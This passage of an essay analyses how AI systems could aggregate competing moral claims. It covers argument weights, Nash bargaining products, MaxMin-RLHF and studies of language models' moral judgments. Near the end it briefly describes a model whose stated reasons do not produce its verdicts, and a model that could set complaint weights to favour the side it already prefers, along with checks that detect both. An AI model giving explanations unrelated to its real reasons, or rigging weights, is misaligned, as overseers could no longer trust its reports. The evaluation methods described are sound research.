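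If nine relatives also want to know, each as strongly as the partner does, summing would favour disclosure by 20 to 3. The assistant still keeps the secret, because no single argument for disclosure weighs more than 2. With the rescue figures as weights, the design gives the same verdicts as the unmodified version of Scanlon's test, for both paraplegias and headaches.

The design reaches no verdict when David needs all of the drug and five others need a fifth each. David has an argument against giving the drug to the five with a weight of 100, and each of the five has an argument for it with the same weight. Since neither weight is lower, David's argument defeats each of theirs and each of theirs defeats his. The system first accepts arguments that nothing defeats, then adds any that the accepted ones defend. Here every argument about the act has another that defeats it, so the system accepts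 none of them.

Designers would have to add a rule for cases where the procedure gives no verdict. If the system does nothing, all six people die. A coin toss would follow Taurek, and a rule that favors the larger group in a tie would give the answer most people want. But none of these rules comes from comparing the arguments, so the designers would still have to decide whether the numbers should count.

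The weights also fit badly with Scanlon's requirement that complaints rest on generic reasons. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues regard their reasons as generic because the reasons appeal to broad values that anyone could cite, yet each person can weigh those values differently. A football fan who gives a missed goal a weight of 6 would defeat someone who gives a lost finger a weight of 5. A depressed person who attaches almost no weight to survival could lose to someone with a headache. Fixing the weights by type of loss would prevent both results. In practice, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect system designers to assign the weights or infer them from context. They acknowledge that the link between a weight and a reasonable rejection is still informal.

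### Multiplying gains

Another approach asks what people would agree to if they bargained. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, define a contract as an agreement that leaves each person better off, in expectation, than their best alternative. One ideal they consider comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to the bargaining problem maximizes the product of everyone's gains:

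Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is what person i gains from arrangement x compared with having no agreement. For the same total gain, the product is larger when the gains are shared more equally. For example, gains of 50 and 50 multiply to 2,500, while gains of 90 and 10 multiply to 900.

In a rescue, the natural baseline is that nobody gets help. David gains nothing if the rescuer saves the five, and the five gain nothing if the rescuer saves David, so the product of the gains is zero either way. By this measure, saving five people is no better than saving one or saving nobody.

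A lottery avoids the zeros if one multiplies people's expected gains. Suppose the five have a probability p of being the group that survives. The product is then (100p)⁵ × 100(1 − p). The hundreds are a constant factor, so the best lottery maximizes p⁵(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6. A lottery weighted by group size would give the five the same chance.

The formula gives bad results when the claims differ in size. If nine people have headaches and one person is dying, the product is (0.01p)⁹ × 100(1 − p). The sizes of the claims again drop out as constant factors, so the best lottery maximizes p⁹(1 − p) and gives the people with headaches a 9/10 chance of being helped. With 10,001 headaches, the dying person's chance falls to 1 in 10,002. Summing would never sacrifice a life to cure nine headaches, so the contractualist formula does far worse here than the method it was supposed to improve on.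 Real bargainers might avoid this result, because people with headaches would give up their chances for little in return. But the dying person would then have to pay them to be rescued, which also seems wrong.

This lottery also depends on people counting a chance of rescue as a gain. Levine and colleagues write their objective as the expected value of the product of people's gains. If gains mean what people actually receive, each outcome leaves someone with no gain, so every lottery scores zero as well.

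Moore and colleagues avoid zeros by keeping every utility at one or above, where the product works like a sum of logarithms. Enough headaches then outweigh a death. The number needed depends on whether we multiply each person's final level of well-being plus one, as before, or each person's gain from the rescue plus one.

| Number needed to outweigh one death | Paraplegias | Lost fingers | Headaches |
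|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 | 21 | 10,001 |
| Product of levels plus one | 10 | 91 | about 46,600 |
| Product of gains plus one | 2 | 3 | 464 |

Adding one to each gain and multiplying the results lets three lost fingers outweigh a death, because this amounts to summing logarithms, which shrink large gains the most. The verdict also depends on the unit. If the same losses are measured in hundredths of a point, a death becomes 10,000 and a headache 1, and 14 headaches outweigh a death. Changing everybody's unit in this way does not affect the verdict of a plain sum, or of a product of gains without the added one.

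### How popular the product was

The main evidence that people favor the product of the benefits comes from a 2024 experiment by Moore and colleagues. They asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals from a local health department, which differed in how much they would help each of three groups. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another would cut it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

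In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the figures favoured the product in 116 of 216 answers and the sum in 37. When participants saw a chart that showed each proposal's total as an area, they favoured the product in 165 of 216 answers and the sum in 26, although such a chart might be expected to increase support for the sum.

The answers without charts are less reliable. When the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, only 56 of 132 answers chose it, compared with the 44 expected from guessing. With the area chart, 97 did. The preference for the product over the sum is still large in both conditions, and participants also favoured the product over raising the lowest benefit as far as possible.

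This is evidence that people like to share benefits among groups. It is weak evidence about rescues, because in the main scenarios every group got something and nobody had to die for others to gain. GPT-4, then a leading model, leaned towards the product even more than the human participants did. But when the two rules agreed, it often did not choose the proposal that was best under both, so it was probably not calculating either.

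### Cheaper ways to reach agreement

Nobody can work out an ideal bargain for every decision, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI choose among methods that take less effort. It could simulate a negotiation, predict what would happen if everyone did the same thing, or apply a rule that earlier agreements support. The AI would pick the method it expects to best balance the product of the parties' gains against the effort of finding a solution.

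The formula for this balance needs more work, because it would make how long the AI should deliberate depend on the choice of unit. With six people, measuring utility in units ten times as fine multiplies the product by a million, but it multiplies a loss in the same units by only ten.

Some of the methods that need little computation are also forms of summing. One applies fixed weights to people's welfare and maximizes the expected total, and Levine and colleagues suggest that equal weights might be a reasonable default. Their simplest simulated negotiation also maximizes the bargainers' total benefit. An AI might therefore switch to a plain sum if it found bargaining too slow in an emergency, which is when rescue cases arise.

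The researchers tested four language models on 120 easy and 120 hard cases. In the hard cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone. For example, an AI agent might need to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot contact. In the easy cases, breaking the rule would do more harm and would benefit only the rule-breaker, and only slightly. The researchers used four prompts, which instructed the models to give only an answer, to reason from rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

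| Prompt | Easy cases | Hard cases | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Nearly perfect | Noticeably less accurate | Very short |
| Rules | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Short |
| Simulated negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| Choose between the two | Nearly perfect | High accuracy | In between |

The researchers set the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone. The negotiation prompt told the models to look for the same thing, so its high score shows that the models could follow the instruction, not that the instruction leads to the right answers. In the hard cases, even the person whom the rule protects would gain from the exception, so the experiment does not test whether a simulated negotiation would sacrifice one person for many others. Levine and colleagues distinguish mutual benefit from Scanlon's standard of what nobody could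 reasonably reject, and say that much of their framework could work with either.

### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also change what preference training maximizes. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that trains a language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. The method first sorts annotators into groups by alternately assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each reward model on the annotators assigned to it. Then, at each training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

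In a small test with film reviews, 80 per cent of the simulated annotators preferred positive responses and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long responses, while the new method produced positive, short ones. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the model from ordinary training beat the original in 56 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. With the new method, the figures were about 58 and 56 per cent.

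These groups wanted different styles of answer, and one answer could satisfy both. Satisfying both is harder in a rescue, and the result depends on where each group's reward scale starts. Suppose there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. One group is a single dying person, the other is people with headaches, and the model cures the headaches with probability p.

| What the rewards measure | Dying person's expected reward | Each headache sufferer's expected reward | Chance that the model saves the dying person |
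|---|---|---|---|
| Final well-being | 100(1 − p) | 99.99 + 0.01p | 99.99% |
| Gain over no rescue | 100(1 − p) | 0.01p | 0.01% |

The policy that is best for the worst-off group gives both groups the same expected reward. If the rewards measure final well-being, this policy almost always helps the dying person. If they measure gains, it nearly always helps the person with a headache, who can never gain more than 0.01 points and so looks worst off. A developer cannot learn which scale is correct from comparisons between responses, because adding 50 points to all of one group's rewards predicts the same choices. The added points can change which group has the minimum, although they would not change which policy has the highest sum.

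Weidinger and colleagues avoided this problem in their tree-harvesting game because the assistant could count each player's trees. In other settings, someone has to supply a measure of how badly off people are. Even with a good measure, the method protects groups, not individuals, because it averages within each group. Both tests used only two groups, so one person's unusual and very serious claim could have little effect on the average of a group whose other members mostly want something else. The guaranteed minimum that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested protects each person.

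Worst-off-group training does not settle the numbers problem either. If David is one group and the five are another, their expected rewards are equal when each group has an even chance, so the trained model would in effect toss a coin.

### People who exaggerate

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that people could manipulate the weights they report to control which arguments win. If a death counts as a loss of 100 points, someone with a headache could outweigh it by reporting a loss of 101. A cap on the weights helps, and it helps more when an AI compares single complaints than when it sums them. If the cap is 100 points and one of a hundred people with headaches reports the maximum, while the others report 0.01 points each, the headaches sum to 100.99 and outweigh the death. If the AI compares single complaints, the exaggeration produces only a tie, and further exaggerations add nothing.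 But the exaggerator could still win if the system breaks the tie by tossing a coin.

The product of gains protects better against this kind of lie. If someone multiplies all their reported gains by a thousand, the product for every option is a thousand times as large and the ranking stays the same. A majority vote is also immune, since it doesn't count how strongly people prefer an option. Both methods resist the lie by ignoring how large one person's stake is compared with another's, which is also why both can favour preventing a few headaches over saving a life. The product is still open to other lies, such as pretending to have a good alternative to an agreement. This makes the person's gain from the agreement look smaller, so the others may have to offer more to secure it.

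Generic reasons offer a better compromise. If the system assigns the same weight to every lost finger, people can't gain by saying how much they mind losing one. They can still lie about whether they are about to lose a finger, but a doctor can check that.

### What current models decide

Most deployed language models have no explicit procedure of this kind, and researchers can only infer one from the models' answers. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, such as trolley, transplant and overcrowded lifeboat cases. Without further instructions, nine of the ten prioritized avoiding direct harm to a person over reducing total harm.

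A refusal to sum would produce these answers, but so would a simple rule against killing. A model with that rule may refuse to push one person off a footbridge to stop a trolley and still add up headaches when it only has to decide whom to rescue. The models also followed rules such as "avoid killing" more reliably than instructions to minimize total harm, so some of their reluctance to sum may come from difficulty comparing total harms.

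Singh and colleagues then told the models which priorities to follow. All ten changed their behaviour to some extent, but several did not consistently follow an order such as humans before animals and animals before robots. This suggests a risk for developers who want to install a contractualist procedure through instructions, because a model can give acceptable answers by default and still fail to apply the procedure when it conflicts with those defaults. Larger models may do better. The largest in this test had 26 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

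*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 scenarios. Each model gave a verdict and then chose a label for its ethical framework from six options, including "contractualist". At least three quarters of the labels were "utilitarian" or "deontological" (based on duties), and only a minority were "contractualist".

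Madur ran every model with and without extra reasoning. The extra reasoning changed the label a model gave its verdict in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the verdict itself in only 1 to 9 per cent. The label was less stable than the verdict in every model. A contractualist label is therefore little evidence that the model compared complaints to reach its verdict.

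### Telling the procedure from its vocabulary

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that a model that favours the worst off might be following Rawls's principle, averaging the opinions in its training data, repeating the views of educated professionals, or using language that its later training rewarded. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator has to change the cases and see which verdicts change.

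The first thing to change is how losses are distributed among people. Unlike Scanlon's test, summing treats a thousand headaches the same whether one person has them all or a thousand people have one each.

| A lost finger or | Summing helps | Comparing single complaints helps |
|---|---|---|
| One person with 1,000 headaches | The person with headaches | The person with headaches |
| 1,000 people with one headache each | The people with headaches | The person losing a finger |

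If the system favours the finger in both rows, it may be giving headaches a very low weight. The checker should then raise the number of headaches until the first verdict changes, and use the same number in the second row. A system that sums will change both verdicts at the same number, while one that compares single complaints will never change the second. The choice between one death and three paraplegias then helps distinguish Scanlon's unmodified test, which favours saving the one, from limited aggregation, which favours saving the three.

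Next, the checker should describe the same choice in different ways. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair have the same two possible outcomes, but inaction leads to a different one in each. In one pair, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if asked to, or will do it unless stopped. A model that answers "no" to intervening both times has no consistent view about the deer. The eight models they tested answered "no" both times in 6 to 55 per cent of pairs. Ethical theories disagree about these scenarios, and the rates were lower on scenarios drawn at random. For a rescue, a lifeboat could already be heading for the five in one version and for David in the other.

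Each choice needs several runs, and the checker should examine them one by one. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) averaged four models' choices over six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. The averaging created the appearance of a stable ranking, in which all four models put the same moral principle first and the same one last. A similar average could make a system look as though it always put the strongest complaint first when it did so only for some injuries or wordings.

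A system that its developers describe as Rawlsian needs different changes. Neuman recommends comparing its choices when it has no assigned identity, when it has a particular one, when it does not know which position it will occupy, and when it has an equal chance of each. In the earlier choice among three policies, a system that reasons like Harsanyi's chooser should pick policy X once it learns that the chances are equal, because X has the highest average, while a system that follows maximin should stay with policy Y. Using invented group names or making a historically dominant group the poorest helps to show whether the system is responding to who is worst off or to familiar labels.

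The checker should also test the reasons a system gives. If the system says it saved someone because theirs was the strongest complaint, the checker can reduce that person's loss to a headache and change nothing else. If the verdict and the explanation both stay the same, the explanation did not produce the verdict. The checker can also tell the system to maximize the total instead. If the system gives the same answer under both instructions in a case where the two procedures disagree, it is failing to follow at least one of them.

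In a design like that of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, the checker can read the arguments and confirm that the number of people doesn't affect the result. But the weights could still be biased. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest that a language model could construct the relevant arguments from a description of the case. If the same model also sets the weights, it could give the dying person 100 points or 10 depending on which side it already favours, and the formal comparison would only reproduce that preference. To prevent this, the checker can have the model weigh each complaint separately, without telling it what the other complaints are or how many people share them.
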